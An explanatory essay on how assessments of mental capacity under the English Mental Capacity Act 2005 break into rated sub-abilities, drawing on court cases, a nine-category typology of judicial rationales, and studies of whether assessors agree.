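# Breaking judgements of decision-making competence into rated sub-abilities, and testing whether raters agree

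## What a judgement of decision-making capacity is and why it is hard to make consistently

Decision-making capacity is a person's ability to make a specific decision at a specific time. Lawyers and clinicians also call it mental capacity or competence. It matters most in medicine and social care, where an adult's consent or refusal normally determines what happens. If a doctor, social worker or judge finds that someone lacks the capacity to make a decision, another person makes it instead. Assessors do not always agree about who has capacity. Researchers have tried to reduce this disagreement by splitting the judgement into sub-abilities, such as remembering or reasoning, which an assessor can rate separately.

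39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* (2012), a barristers' note on an English case, describes an 82-year-old woman, called KK by the court, who had Parkinson's disease, vascular dementia and paralysis down her left side. She was living in a nursing home and wanted to go back to her rented bungalow. The independent psychiatrist and all the professionals involved thought she lacked capacity to decide where to live. One of their main worries was that she had used an emergency call line 1,097 times in about six months. Mr Justice Baker heard KK give evidence herself and concluded that she had capacity. She knew that she would need carers four times a day, that she might be lonely, and that nights alone would be riskier. She said bluntly that if a fall at home killed her, then so be it, which persuaded him that she had weighed the danger. He also found that nobody had given her full details of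 the care she could have at home, which had undermined the experts' assessment. They should have asked her to compare the nursing home with a well-supported return, not with going home to little or no help.

Baker accepted that KK might miss some of the finer detail and might play down some of her needs, but he still had to rule that she either had capacity or lacked it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains why. Mental abilities fall along a spectrum, but nobody can "sort of" have authority over a decision, because either the patient has the final say or someone else does. Every assessment therefore ends in an overall judgement, a single yes or no about the case as a whole. Both kinds of mistake are serious, since a wrong yes leaves a person unprotected when they cannot decide for themselves, and a wrong no takes away their power to direct their own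 life.

### The functional model

Under older, status-based approaches, a diagnosis could be enough to strip a person's decisions of legal force. Most late twentieth-century reforms replaced these with the functional model, in which the assessor asks what the person can do when deciding. *Taking capacity seriously* (Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues, 2019) traces the English version partly to a 1994 case, *Re C*, in which a psychiatric patient with schizophrenia went to court to stop a hospital from amputating his gangrenous leg without his consent. The judge, following a psychiatric expert's analysis, divided deciding into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. He found that the patient had managed all three in his own way, even though schizophrenia had impaired his general capacity.

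The functional model ties each finding to one decision. In a recent case, *Bristol City Council v CC & Ors* (Theis, 2026), a clinical psychologist assessed a man of 23 with a learning disability and psychosis. He concluded that the man had capacity to enter into a tenancy agreement but lacked it for decisions about his care, his contact with other people and his overall finances. Whether he thought the man could decide where to live depended on how the question was put. He thought the man unable to decide about residence in general, but able to choose a home once others had settled what care would come with each option. Under questioning he agreed that the man could decide to live with his grandmother, the one concrete option available, but he still thought that properly weighing the choice meant understanding at least one alternative. Two careful assessors could easily disagree here by framing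 the decision differently, before either had rated any ability. A similar problem had arisen in KK's case.

A finding also holds only for the time of the decision. The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* of 2007 illustrates this with a fictional Mr Elliott, who is 87, has a poor short-term memory and often forgets to eat. His daughter talks to him about residential care and concludes that he understands the risks of living alone and has capacity to accept them. Two months later he breaks his leg, becomes confused and depressed in hospital, and again says he wants to go home. His ability to weigh that choice may have changed, and this time the staff doubt his capacity and call in a specialist.

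### The criteria of the Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales the functional model takes its statutory form in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Under section 3, a person is unable to make a decision if they are unable to do any one of the following:

- understand the information relevant to the decision;
- retain that information;
- use or weigh it as part of making the decision;
- communicate the decision, by speech, sign language or any other means.

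A person who lacks any one of the listed abilities is unable to make the decision. This includes someone who understands and remembers all the relevant information but cannot use or weigh it. A person counts as able to understand if they can follow an explanation suited to their circumstances, for instance in simple language or with pictures. Someone who can retain the information for only a short time may still be able to make the decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, and of not deciding.

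A person lacks capacity only if their inability to make the decision results from an impairment or disturbance in the way their mind or brain works. This covers far more than psychiatric diagnoses, and can include dementia, concussion and drunkenness. The Court of Appeal stressed in 2013 that the impairment must cause the inability, not merely exist alongside it. The 2007 Code tells assessors to look for an impairment first. Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen (2025), in *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update*, point out that this is wrong, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2021 that the assessor starts with whether the person is able to make the decision. An assessor who starts with the diagnosis is more likely to fall back on judging capacity by diagnosis.

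The Act also sets out general principles that favour a finding of capacity. Assessors must presume that an adult has capacity, and anyone who claims otherwise must show that the adult more likely than not lacks it. Before concluding that someone lacks capacity, assessors must take all practicable steps to help the person decide. An unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity.

### The four-abilities model

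The most influential model not set out in legislation comes from the American researchers Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, who based it on a review of legal cases and academic writing. It has four parts: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. Appreciation means applying information to one's own situation, as well as understanding it in general.

Each ability can fail while the others look sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a failure of appreciation with an elderly woman who can repeat her surgeons' warning that her gangrenous feet may kill her, but then talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. A patient with locked-in syndrome who thinks clearly but cannot speak, gesture or even blink lacks only the ability to express a choice. A failure of reasoning alone would be a patient who grasps the facts and accepts that they apply to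 her, but cannot weigh an operation's benefits against its risks. A failure of understanding alone would be a patient who knows he is ill and can compare simple options, but cannot take in what the operation would do, however plainly the surgeon explains it. This last kind is probably the hardest to find, because people can hardly apply or weigh facts they have not grasped.

The American and English lists overlap but do not match. Retaining information is a separate criterion only in the English Act. Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021), in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, note that the word "appreciation" was purposely left out of the Act because people expected it to cause complications. Some researchers place appreciation under "understand". Others take "use" to cover appreciation and "weigh" to cover reasoning. Kane and colleagues regard these interpretations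 as conjecture. Two assessors could therefore agree completely about the woman with gangrene, including what is wrong with her thinking, and still cite different criteria in their reports.

### Where assessors disagree

The best evidence on contested cases comes from Ruck Keene and colleagues, who searched ten years of published judgments from the Court of Protection, the specialist court that applies the Act, and from appeals against its rulings. They found 40 cases with an explicit dispute about a person's current capacity. Judges ruled that the person had capacity in 13 cases, lacked it in 22, and had it for only some of the decisions in 5.

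Experts or professionals disagreed in 15 of the 40 cases, all of them among the 35 in which the court had evidence from an independent expert. In 10 of the 15, independent experts disagreed with the health or social care staff looking after the person. In 4, the independent experts disagreed only among themselves, and in 1 they disagreed both with the staff and among themselves. In the other 20 cases with independent evidence, the professionals were unanimous, but the judge overruled them in 4, each time finding that the person had capacity.

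These figures do not measure how often assessors disagree in ordinary practice, because the researchers selected cases that were disputed and published judgments are a tiny fraction of the court's work. The counts also do not separate disagreements that arose because assessors applied the criteria differently from those that arose because they had seen the person in different circumstances. I expect the second cause to matter a good deal when a visiting expert disagrees with daily carers.

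The disputes mostly concern one criterion, the ability to use or weigh information. In 23 cases, judges found incapacity and named at least one inability. They cited inability to use or weigh information in 21 of these cases, and in 7 it was the only inability they cited. They cited inability to understand in 15 cases, but only 2 of those cited nothing else. They never cited inability to retain information on its own, and they never cited inability to communicate at all.

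Official guidance is least detailed on using or weighing information. The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* has two short paragraphs on it. Its two examples are a person with anorexia whose compulsion not to eat is too strong to ignore, and a person with serious brain damage who acts on impulse. Kane and colleagues found no detail in the national clinical guidelines on what counts as an inability to use or weigh information. In October 2025 the UK government announced a consultation that would inform a revised code.

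More guidance would help, but the criterion itself is part of the difficulty. A judge held in 2015 that people do not fail it merely because their values lead them to give some information no weight. The assessor therefore has to distinguish a person who cannot weigh a risk from one who has weighed it and does not much care, and the two may give the same answers. In a 2016 case about a young woman with a learning disability and autism, an expert quoted her replies as signs of incapacity. The judge thought they could equally have shown naivety or embarrassment and, after listening to her in court, found that she had capacity. Assessors' own values also interfere with the judgement. Baker warned in KK's case that professionals and judges may feel drawn towards whichever finding keeps a vulnerable person safe.

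The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the functional test. In a 2014 comment quoted by Ruck Keene and colleagues, the committee objects that assessors presume they can accurately judge the inner workings of the mind, and then deny equal recognition before the law to anyone who fails the test.

### Rated breakdowns, reliability and validity

To give an overall judgement, an assessor considers the whole case and answers yes or no. In a rated breakdown, the assessor rates each sub-ability separately and then combines the ratings into a verdict. If two psychiatrists disagree about a patient like KK, their overall judgements don't show where they disagree. A breakdown might show that both think her understanding is sound but differ over whether she can weigh the risk of a fall, which gives them something definite to ask her about. The sub-abilities can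 come from a model, as in scored interviews built on the four abilities, or from past rulings, as in the nine-category typology that Kane and colleagues drew from court judgments.

Inter-rater reliability is how far independent raters give the same rating to the same case. Researchers often report it as kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. Validity is whether the rating measures what it is meant to measure, which agreement alone does not show. Two doctors who treated every refusal of medical advice as incapacity would agree perfectly, but both would be wrong in law. The professionals in KK's case were unanimous, but the judge decided they had assessed her against the wrong choice.

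Validity is harder to check than reliability, because there is no independent record of who really has capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which researchers assessed ten young women with anorexia with the most widely used four-abilities interview. The women scored about as well as healthy people on understanding and reasoning. Yet most intended to keep losing weight, and thinness mattered more to them than family, work or life itself. Some theorists think such patients clearly lack capacity and that testing the four abilities misses this. Others answer that people are entitled to unusual values, and that a test that penalised them would threaten everyone who disagrees with their doctor. Agreement between raters on the women's scores would not help settle this dispute.

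## How a list of sub-abilities was drawn from court judgments

People rarely fit the criteria of the Mental Capacity Act neatly. A patient may, for example, deny being ill, or accept the illness but seem not to care how it will end. In *The MCA and the translation gap*, a Mental Capacity Law and Policy blog post, Nuala Kane and Alex Ruck Keene say they wanted to close the gap between the Act's terms and what professionals see. They used Court of Protection judgments because these quote professional evidence at length and show judges questioning it.

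The researchers worked from rationales, the explanations that judges or experts give for finding that a person has or lacks capacity. A rationale might be that a woman does not connect sex with pregnancy. Saying only that she cannot understand the relevant information about contraception would repeat the statute without explaining the finding. The researchers sorted these rationales into a typology, a defined list of categories.

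### From 433 judgments to nine categories

Kane and colleagues started with all 407 Court of Protection judgments held in two legal databases on 11 September 2018, and 26 Court of Appeal judgments in cases that had begun in the Court of Protection. Kane, a psychiatrist, searched each judgment for the word "capacity" and read the surrounding text. She kept a judgment if it concerned an adult and explained why that person could or could not make a particular decision. She excluded most of them because they dealt only with other matters, such as the person's best interests. That left 131 judgments. Dementia was the most common condition (46 judgments), followed by intellectual disability (36) and chronic psychosis (24). The most common decisions concerned medical treatment and where to live. In 95 of the 131 judgments, the judge found that the person lacked capacity.

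The researchers let the categories emerge from the text instead of sorting it under the Act's four criteria. They worked in rounds, each time on a fresh random sample:

1. All four researchers independently read 10% of the text and marked the relevant passages. They then agreed on 28 codes, deliberately casting the net wide.
2. Kane and Scott Kim separately applied the 28 codes to 10% of the remaining text, compared results and reduced the codes to 12 categories.
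3. All four tried out the 12 categories on another 10% and refined them.
4. Kane and Kim coded two more samples of 10%, discussing their discrepancies after each, and finished with nine categories.

The two of them then tested the nine categories on a further sample and agreed with a kappa of 0.63. Kane then coded all 131 judgments by herself, so the published counts reflect one person's reading, though two or more researchers had analysed 60% of the text at some stage.

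The researchers used "latent" coding, which sorts passages by meaning rather than wording. For example, a passage belongs in the subcategory for insight into one's condition or care needs if it conveys that idea, even if the word "insight" doesn't appear. Mr Justice Baker's remark that KK knew she would need carers four times a day would count as intact insight. Judgments have no standard format, so a search for fixed words would miss a great deal. However, the categories partly depend on who is reading, and the researchers acknowledge that people with other backgrounds might have labelled or grouped the rationales differently. All four researchers already knew the academic literature on capacity, including its theoretical concepts, so it is not very surprising that "appreciation" became a category.

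### The nine categories

The coding produced 1,416 text units, or passages containing a rationale. The table lists each category as an inability, although the researchers also used the categories for passages in which the ability was judged intact. The subcategory counts add up to more than their category's total because a passage could go under more than one subcategory.

| Category | What the person cannot do | Example from a judgment | Text units |
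|---|---|---|---|
| 1. To grasp information or concepts | Take in relevant facts or ideas on a purely intellectual level | A woman could not link sex to pregnancy | 284 |
| 2. To imagine or abstract | Consider options that are not familiar or physically present | A woman struggled to picture herself in a different setting | 113 |
| 3. To remember | Recall facts or events needed for the decision | A man had no memory of making two powers of attorney | 192 |
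| 4. To appreciate | Apply information to oneself | See the three subcategories | 585 |
| 4a. Delusions or confabulations | Apply it, because of false beliefs or false memories | A patient thought "screen things" had put the tumour in her body | 122 |
| 4b. Insight into condition or care needs | Apply it, because of a lack of insight | A patient denied having schizophrenia and so saw no need for supported housing | 239 |
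| 4c. Other appreciation | Apply it, for some other reason or none stated | A man did not see that the person he was counting on would never look after him | 247 |
| 5. To value or care | Care about something relevant, because of apathy or an overwhelming attachment, fear or other emotion | A compulsion to keep out calories trumped everything else | 60 |
| 6. To think through the decision non-impulsively | Stop and think before deciding or acting | Frontal lobe damage left a person working on impulse | 24 |
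| 7. To reason | Carry out the basic mechanics of reasoning | See the three subcategories | 213 |
| 7a. Flexible thinking | Respond to contrary evidence or concerns | Once a woman had a fixed idea, she could hardly take in conflicting information | 84 |
| 7b. Balancing pros and cons | Compare benefits and risks | A woman became distressed and disengaged when asked to weigh up a treatment | 74 |
| 7c. Other reasoning | Reason in some more general way | A woman became thought-disordered when asked if she might answer some letters | 62 |
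| 8. To give coherent reasons | Give any reasons, or reasons that do not contradict each other | A man could not explain coherently why he wanted to stay where he lived | 58 |
| 9. To express a stable preference | Keep to one preference long enough for others to identify it or act on it | A person went from opposing sterilisation to requesting it immediately, then back again | 34 |

According to Kane and colleagues, the ability to imagine or abstract was a new category in the capacity literature. It is also one of the more useful categories because it suggests how to help the person decide. For example, someone who cannot picture life in a new flat may be able to decide after visiting it.

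The list has no category for people who cannot communicate at all, such as a patient with locked-in syndrome who cannot even blink. The ninth category comes closest, but it covers people who express too many preferences. This is probably because incapacity of this kind is obvious, so judges seldom need to explain why a person who cannot communicate lacks capacity.

### Pairs that are easy to confuse

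Grasping information means understanding it intellectually and in general terms, while appreciating it means recognizing that it applies to oneself. The woman who could repeat her surgeons' warning about her gangrenous feet, but expected her feet to heal, grasped the information without appreciating it. An assessor who only asks patients to repeat an explanation in their own words will miss this failure.

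Appreciating and valuing are harder to tell apart. A person who fails to appreciate a risk does not accept that it applies to them, while a person who fails to value it accepts this but cannot care about it enough to take some of the options seriously. For example, a woman with anorexia who insists she is not underweight fails to appreciate the risk, but if she agrees that she may starve to death and cannot let that count against her fear of calories, she fails to value it.

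Assessors also have to distinguish this category from simply having unusual values. The researchers stress the difference, and their example of an intact ability to value is a woman who acknowledged her prognosis and chose to give it no weight, given her own outlook. But their definition does not include a way to separate the two. Some judges have looked at the person's history. In a 2015 case about a woman refusing life-saving treatment, which Ruck Keene and colleagues describe, the judge gave particular weight to what her family said about her outlook and values. That works when an illness is recent and the family remembers the person before it, but it would help much less with someone who has had anorexia since the age of 13.

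The reasons a person gives an assessor may not reflect how the person reasoned. Someone may weigh a choice properly but explain it badly, and a fluent speaker may offer good reasons that had little to do with the choice. Giving coherent reasons was the only category in which judges and experts mentioned the ability more often than the inability. This suggests that they more readily treat good reasons as a sign of capacity than poor reasons as a sign of incapacity. If so, that seems right, since many capable people cannot explain why they want to live where they do.

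### What the counts show

Appreciation accounted for 585 of the 1,416 text units (41%), even though the word is not in the Act. The largest of its three subcategories was the leftover one, "other appreciation", with 247 units. The typology is therefore least specific about the failure that courts discuss most, and an assessor who writes that a patient "fails to appreciate" the risks has not explained what is going wrong.

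Overall, 73% of text units described an inability and 27% an intact ability. This split is roughly what one would expect, given how often the judges found incapacity. Impulsiveness was the most one-sided category, and the researchers give no example of a judge or expert citing an intact ability to think a decision through.

The mix of rationales varied with diagnosis:

| Diagnosis | Judgments | Text units | Most common rationale | Second most common |
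|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual disability | 36 | 477 | Grasp (31%) | Appreciate (30%) |
| Dementia | 46 | 459 | Appreciate (41%) | Remember (30%) |
| Chronic psychosis | 24 | 276 | Appreciate (60%) | Grasp (13%) |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 13 | 208 | Appreciate (34%) | Reason (28%) |
| Acquired brain injury | 11 | 98 | Appreciate (44%) | Grasp (26%) |
| Mood disorder | 8 | 87 | Appreciate (48%) | Grasp (15%) |
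| Personality disorder | 4 | 73 | Appreciate (49%) | Reason (19%) |
| Delirium | 4 | 56 | Appreciate (38%) | Grasp (20%) |
| Eating disorder | 5 | 40 | Appreciate (60%) | Value or care (28%) |

The diagnoses also differed by subcategory. In psychosis, about half of the passages on appreciation concerned delusions or confabulations, compared with 13% in dementia, where lack of insight was more common. In autism, two-thirds of the passages on reasoning concerned inflexible thinking.

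Kane and colleagues find these patterns reassuring because the rationales plausibly explain how each condition could impair a decision, but they warn assessors not to infer a particular inability from a diagnosis. The patterns are weaker evidence than they look, because the Act requires an impairment to cause the inability, which gives experts an incentive to describe inabilities that fit the diagnosis. In addition, more than a quarter of the text units came from people with several conditions, and the researchers counted those units under each condition.

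The lower rows are based on very few people. The number of text units per judgment ranged from 1 to 83, with a median of 7, so one long judgment could shape the whole profile of a rare diagnosis. The counts also measure how much space a rationale took up, not how often it decided a case. If a judge mentions memory ten times but bases the ruling on a delusion mentioned once, the memory category gains ten units and the category covering the delusion gains only one.

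### Influence from other people

Earlier versions of the typology had a tenth category, vulnerability to influence from others. On legal grounds, the researchers dropped it and excluded three judgments in which susceptibility to undue influence was the only rationale. The High Court's inherent jurisdiction, a power outside the Act, lets judges protect adults whose choices are compromised by someone else, but only if the adult has capacity for the decision in question. Classing pressure from a relative as a form of incapacity would therefore move a case from one legal regime to another.

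Ariyo, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Interpersonal influences on decision-making capacity*, returned to the question. They took the 131 judgments, added 17 newer ones and four High Court cases, and looked for statements that a named person's influence had or had not impaired someone's decision-making. They found 54 such statements in 20 judgments and identified five kinds of problem:

- **Inability to preserve independence or free will** (15 statements). A 22-year-old woman with a learning disability switched between wanting to live with her parents and with her boyfriend, sometimes within one conversation.
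- **Influence that restricts the person's perspective** (12 statements). A council suspected that a 94-year-old woman's carers were exaggerating the risk that she would end up in a care home, to make her more dependent on them.
- **Valuing or depending on the relationship** (12 statements). A psychiatrist said that an overwhelming sense of loyalty distorted the decisions of a woman of 82 with dementia, whose daughter and grandson had allegedly abused her emotionally and financially.
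- **General suggestibility** (6 statements). A psychiatrist believed he could have persuaded a woman with schizophrenia to hand over everything she owned in return for help in meeting a celebrity.
- **Denial of facts about the other person or the relationship** (6 statements). A woman with a learning disability would not accept that a man had criminal convictions, although five professionals had told her about them.

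Another 12 statements named no particular mechanism, and some statements fell under more than one heading. The two coders' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.80. New coders would probably agree less, because these two had already coded and discussed the whole sample while devising the scheme.

Several of these problems resemble categories already in the main typology. A person with a restricted perspective has trouble imagining alternatives, and someone who denies a partner's convictions is failing to appreciate a risk. Being unable to give weight to anything except a relationship looks like a failure to value. If so, influence often causes the other inabilities rather than being a separate one, which would be a better reason than the legal one for leaving it off the list. The exception is the most common type, the inability to preserve one's free will, because a woman may grasp, remember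 and appreciate everything relevant and still say whatever her husband wants.

Judges have had trouble with that situation. In 2010 a judge accepted that a married woman with a learning disability understood the information she needed about contraception, but found that she lacked capacity to decide about it because she could not weigh that information under extreme pressure from her husband. Ariyo and colleagues call the judgment legally incoherent because it does not establish whether her disability or her husband caused the inability. After the Court of Appeal insisted in 2013 that the impairment must be the cause, most judges tried to separate the two causes. In the case of the 94-year-old, a social worker blamed the carers and a psychiatrist blamed dementia, and the judge preferred the psychiatrist's view. In 2016 another judge found the two causes hard to separate, and said that coercion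 had worked on the woman in that case only because of her learning disability.

Courts have also treated closeness to a relative differently in different cases. The 82-year-old's loyalty counted against her. But when a man with a brain injury, whose capacity nobody disputed, said he naturally gave weight to his wife's wishes, the judge accepted this as ordinary family life. The courts have not clearly explained the difference between the two cases, and an assessor working only from the nine categories might not ask about either relationship.

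### Lists from legal texts and from clinicians

The four-abilities model, by contrast, built on earlier academic work. Appelbaum and Grisso set out its four skills as legal standards in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso then reviewed American cases and statutes in *Constructing Competence* (2006, first published in 1996) to show that the law contained these four elements. They found that legal standards used only three or four combinations. Some required only a choice and understanding, others added appreciation, and some required all four. The combination of choice, understanding and reasoning was relatively rare.

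They also explain why they left out the reasonableness of the choice, which some earlier writers had listed as a test. Assessors would tend to judge reasonableness by what most patients choose, which would count against anyone who refuses a recommended treatment. And respect for autonomy concerns how a person decides, not whether the result is good.

This approach gives a short list with clear boundaries, suitable for a scored interview. But researchers who read cases with four headings in mind are unlikely to find a fifth. Berg and colleagues also complain that cases and statutes often use words such as "understanding" and "rationality" without defining them, so there was little detail from which to draw finer categories. The four-abilities model does not list imagining and valuing as separate abilities. It does cover people who cannot communicate at all, because the American cases included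 comatose patients.

A third approach is to ask clinicians. Sjöstrand, Karlsson and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, interviewed eight psychiatrists in the Stockholm area for 60 to 90 minutes each about what capacity meant to them and about patients whose capacity was in doubt. The researchers grouped phrases expressing the same idea into subcategories, and then into broader categories. None of the psychiatrists seemed to know the theoretical literature, yet their answers largely matched the four abilities. This match is not fully independent evidence for the four abilities, because the researchers used the established terms as category names wherever the answers fitted.

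Two of the psychiatrists' ideas did not fit the standard model. A couple of psychiatrists treated impulse control as part of capacity, as some English judgments do. Some also linked capacity to making a medically sound decision. They tended to think that psychiatric patients who refused treatment lacked capacity, but that patients with physical illnesses who refused it understood the consequences and were merely being unwise. When asked directly, they generally said that someone with a serious psychiatric disorder could have capacity. Sjöstrand and colleagues suggest that Swedish law encourages this double standard. The law allows involuntary psychiatric treatment without a finding of incapacity, and some of the psychiatrists did not separate the question of whether a patient could be treated involuntarily from whether the patient lacked capacity.

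A typology built from these interviews would therefore include a category that the English Act's principle on unwise decisions forbids. The interviews also cannot show how common the view is, because there were only eight interviewees and some were recruited through one another. But interviews can reveal how clinicians think, including their mistakes, while judgments contain only the reasons that judges are prepared to publish. A judge who privately concludes that a person lacks capacity because their refusal of treatment seems so foolish will probably write about insight instead.

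Interviews can also cover patients whose cases never reach court. Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult Capacity Cases*, asked 26 psychiatrists working in general hospitals in England, Scotland and New Zealand about their hardest assessments, and collected 73 cases. Some of the difficulties were about the patient's abilities, such as deciding whether a patient was refusing dialysis because of depression or because of a reasonable view of a terminal illness. Others were about the assessor or the setting, which a list of the patient's abilities cannot capture. The psychiatrists described staff who were relieved to see a hostile patient discharge himself, and patients who answered only "yes" or "no" because they knew what the questions were for. One psychiatrist would not assess women seeking late abortions because he thought his own beliefs would affect the result.

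### What published judgments leave out

Ruck Keene and colleagues counted 381 published judgments from a period of about ten years, during which the Court of Protection made 222,099 orders. If half of those orders were final and had a judgment attached, which they call a very generous assumption, 0.34% of the judgments would have been published. Most of the unpublished decisions are uncontested orders about someone's property and would contain no interesting reasoning. Selection still matters among the harder cases, however. Guidance issued in 2014 favours publishing judgments about serious medical treatment, deprivation of liberty and moves into or out of institutions, though it does not apply to district judges, who decide most health and welfare cases. High Court judges heard 28 of the 37 Court of Protection disputes in the researchers' earlier study, but made only 4 of the 57 final orders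 in a separate sample of the court's files.

The people in the court cases are also unusual. None of the disputes in the earlier study were about depression or dependence on drugs or alcohol. The larger set of 131 judgments includes a few people with mood disorders, but the listed conditions do not include addiction. The hospital psychiatrists, by contrast, often talked about overdoses, depression and brain damage from alcohol. Patients with this kind of brain damage may speak well in an interview and then fail to do what they said they would. Few of their cases reach court, which may be why impulsiveness has only 24 text units. Even among people with acquired brain injuries, it accounted for only 2 of 98 units.

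Ruck Keene and colleagues argue that the disputes they studied were broadly representative of the court's welfare work, because the conditions and types of decision resembled those in the case files. Ruck Keene's experience as a barrister in the court suggested the same. These are reasonable grounds for treating published cases as typical of the court, but not of hospital wards or care homes, where most assessments take place. Kane and colleagues reply that assessors most need help with hard cases. This is a good defence of the list of categories but not of the frequencies, so the 41% figure is a poor basis for predicting how often appreciation will be the problem on a hospital ward.

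### From description to guidance

The researchers want the typology to guide assessors as well as describe what courts do. At a minimum, they claim that it shows which rationales a court is likely to accept. More ambitiously, they claim that anyone who wants to apply the Act well should look to the reasoning of the specialist court that interprets it, and that the categories will also help wherever the law uses similar criteria.

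The modest claim mostly holds, but the researchers counted every rationale in a judge's discussion of capacity, including those in expert evidence that the judge cited. A rationale could therefore count even if the judge disagreed with the expert. This was probably rare, because judges accepted at least some of the expert evidence in 90% of the cases that had any. Still, counting expert evidence means that the list reflects the thinking of psychiatrists almost as much as that of judges. Experts supplied rationales in 89% of cases and judges in 66%.

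The ambitious claim is harder to defend because the Court of Protection does not follow precedent as other English courts do, so its past judgments are more examples than rules. The researchers also gave every judgment equal weight, regardless of its date or the judge's seniority. The pool therefore includes the 2010 contraception ruling, which three of the four researchers later helped to criticise as incoherent.

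In *Broad concepts and messy realities*, Kim, Kane and colleagues (2021) respond to several objections. One is that the rationales have no legal force because they are not in the Act. The researchers agree that a rationale counts only when an assessor ties it to one of the Act's criteria, but they doubt that anyone could justify applying a phrase as broad as "use or weigh" without such an explanation. Another objection is that the categories are everyday ideas that may not match anything in cognitive neuroscience. The researchers answer that writing the categories down makes them easier for scientists to test and correct. They do not regard the list as complete, and they expect it to change if judges reject a rationale or research undermines one.

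Kane and Ruck Keene write in a blog post that some rationales may be "edgier" than others and need more scrutiny. Kane and colleagues suggest starting with the rarer ones, such as impulsiveness and unstable preferences. Rarity seems a poor guide, since it partly reflects who gets to court. The ability to value or care is a stronger candidate for early scrutiny. It has more than twice as many text units as impulsiveness, and a mistaken finding that someone lacks it could take a decision away from them merely because the assessor does not share their priorities.

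## How overlapping sub-abilities are separated

An assessor who can name what is going wrong in someone's decision still has to say which of the Act's four criteria the person fails, because only those criteria have legal force. The court judgments are a poor guide to this. Kane and colleagues recorded which criterion judges and experts cited alongside each rationale, and found none in 42% of the 1,416 passages. Judges and experts cited a criterion in 78% of the passages about grasping information, but in only 37% of those about memory and 26% of those about stable preferences.

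When they did name a criterion, "understand" was one of the two they cited most often for eight of the nine rationales, all except stable preference. Kim and colleagues say that "use or weigh" was in the top two for six rationales, but the percentages in their table put it there for eight. An assessor who writes only that someone "fails to understand" could therefore mean almost any of these rationales.

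Suppose a patient has a delusion that the hospital kitchen is poisoning him. One assessor writes that he does not understand that his food is safe. Another writes that he understands what the staff say about the food but cannot use that information. Both have seen the same problem, and both judge him not competent, since failing one criterion is enough. But anyone comparing their reports would think they had found different problems, and a third assessor who drew on both might record one failure as two.

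The label can also affect the verdict, because an assessor who records a memory lapse as a failure to understand is more likely to overlook the Act's rule that retaining information briefly can be enough. Kim and colleagues add that overlapping criteria are hard to teach and to study, and that legislators who list four abilities presumably mean four different things.

### Why the criteria overlap

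Judges often recite criteria together out of habit, as in "understands and has retained", when the evidence concerns only one of them. The researchers coded such passages under both criteria, which accounts for some of the overlap in their figures.

A second cause is that the abilities depend on one another. Someone who cannot grasp a fact cannot weigh it either. In one judgment, a man deciding where to live gave too much weight to the basic physical features of each place and too little to location and money. The stated reason was that he had not understood all the relevant information. His inability to weigh the options therefore added nothing to the finding that he had not understood them.

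A person must understand a set of facts to weigh them well, so one judge treated good reasoning as evidence of understanding. But poor reasoning is not evidence of poor understanding, because a person can understand every fact and still be unable to compare them. Kane and colleagues advise assessors to start with the most basic ability that has failed. Similarly, Kim and colleagues consider whether someone can give coherent reasons for a choice only if that person can absorb the basic information.

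The third cause is that ordinary words have several senses, and "understand" is the worst example. People naturally say that a man doesn't understand an explanation if he repeats it correctly but forgets it two minutes later, though the problem is his memory. They also ask whether a patient who can describe a treatment "truly understands" what refusing it would do to her life, which is a question about appreciation. Better drafting of judgments would remove the recited phrases, but two careful assessors could still use the same word in different senses.

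### One criterion for each rationale

Kim and colleagues propose that assessors always say which criterion they are applying, use "understand" only in the narrow sense of grasping information intellectually, and name the rationale whenever they say that someone cannot "use or weigh" information.

The table shows what the courts did and where each rationale goes under the proposal. The percentages are shares of the passages that named at least one criterion, and some add up to more than 100 because judges and experts sometimes cited more than one.

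| Rationale | Passages naming a criterion | Criteria cited most often | Proposed criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp information or concepts | 221 | Understand 90%, use or weigh 12% | Understand |
| Imagine or abstract | 73 | Use or weigh 55%, understand 45% | Use or weigh |
| Remember | 71 | Understand 59%, retain 45% | Retain |
| Appreciate | 325 | Understand 60%, use or weigh 51% | Use or weigh |
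| Value or care | 32 | Use or weigh 91%, understand 13% | Use or weigh |
| Think non-impulsively | 16 | Use or weigh 88%, understand 19% | Use or weigh |
| Reason | 138 | Use or weigh 87%, understand 14% | Use or weigh |
| Give coherent reasons | 19 | Use or weigh 63%, understand 37% | Use or weigh |
| Express a stable preference | 9 | Communicate 44%, use or weigh 44% | Communicate |

Narrowing the meaning of "understand" is safe only if other criteria cover whatever the narrower meaning leaves out. Kim and colleagues argue that they always do. Forgetting falls under "retain", and failing to apply information to oneself falls under "use or weigh". It is less clear where a failure of imagination belongs. For example, a woman may comprehend that she might have to move but be unable to picture living anywhere else. Kim and colleagues think it is at least as natural to say that she cannot use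 this information as to say that she does not understand it.

The proposal often departs from the courts' usage. Of the 469 passages that cited "understand", only 200 were about grasping information. In the other 269, or 57%, an assessor following the new rules would have to cite something else. Some of these are recited phrases, but in many the judge used "understand" to mean "appreciate". Kim and colleagues say that the Act permits the narrow sense of grasping information, but not that it requires it. Their rule is best seen as a convention that assessors could agree on.

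The narrow sense of "understand" also makes "use or weigh" very broad. Six of the nine types of rationale would fall under it, making up about two-thirds of all the rationales the researchers coded, and more than half of those are appreciation. Readers would learn even less than they do now from the statement that someone "cannot use or weigh the information", so the proposal would do little good if assessors adopted the narrow sense of "understand" but didn't name the rationale.

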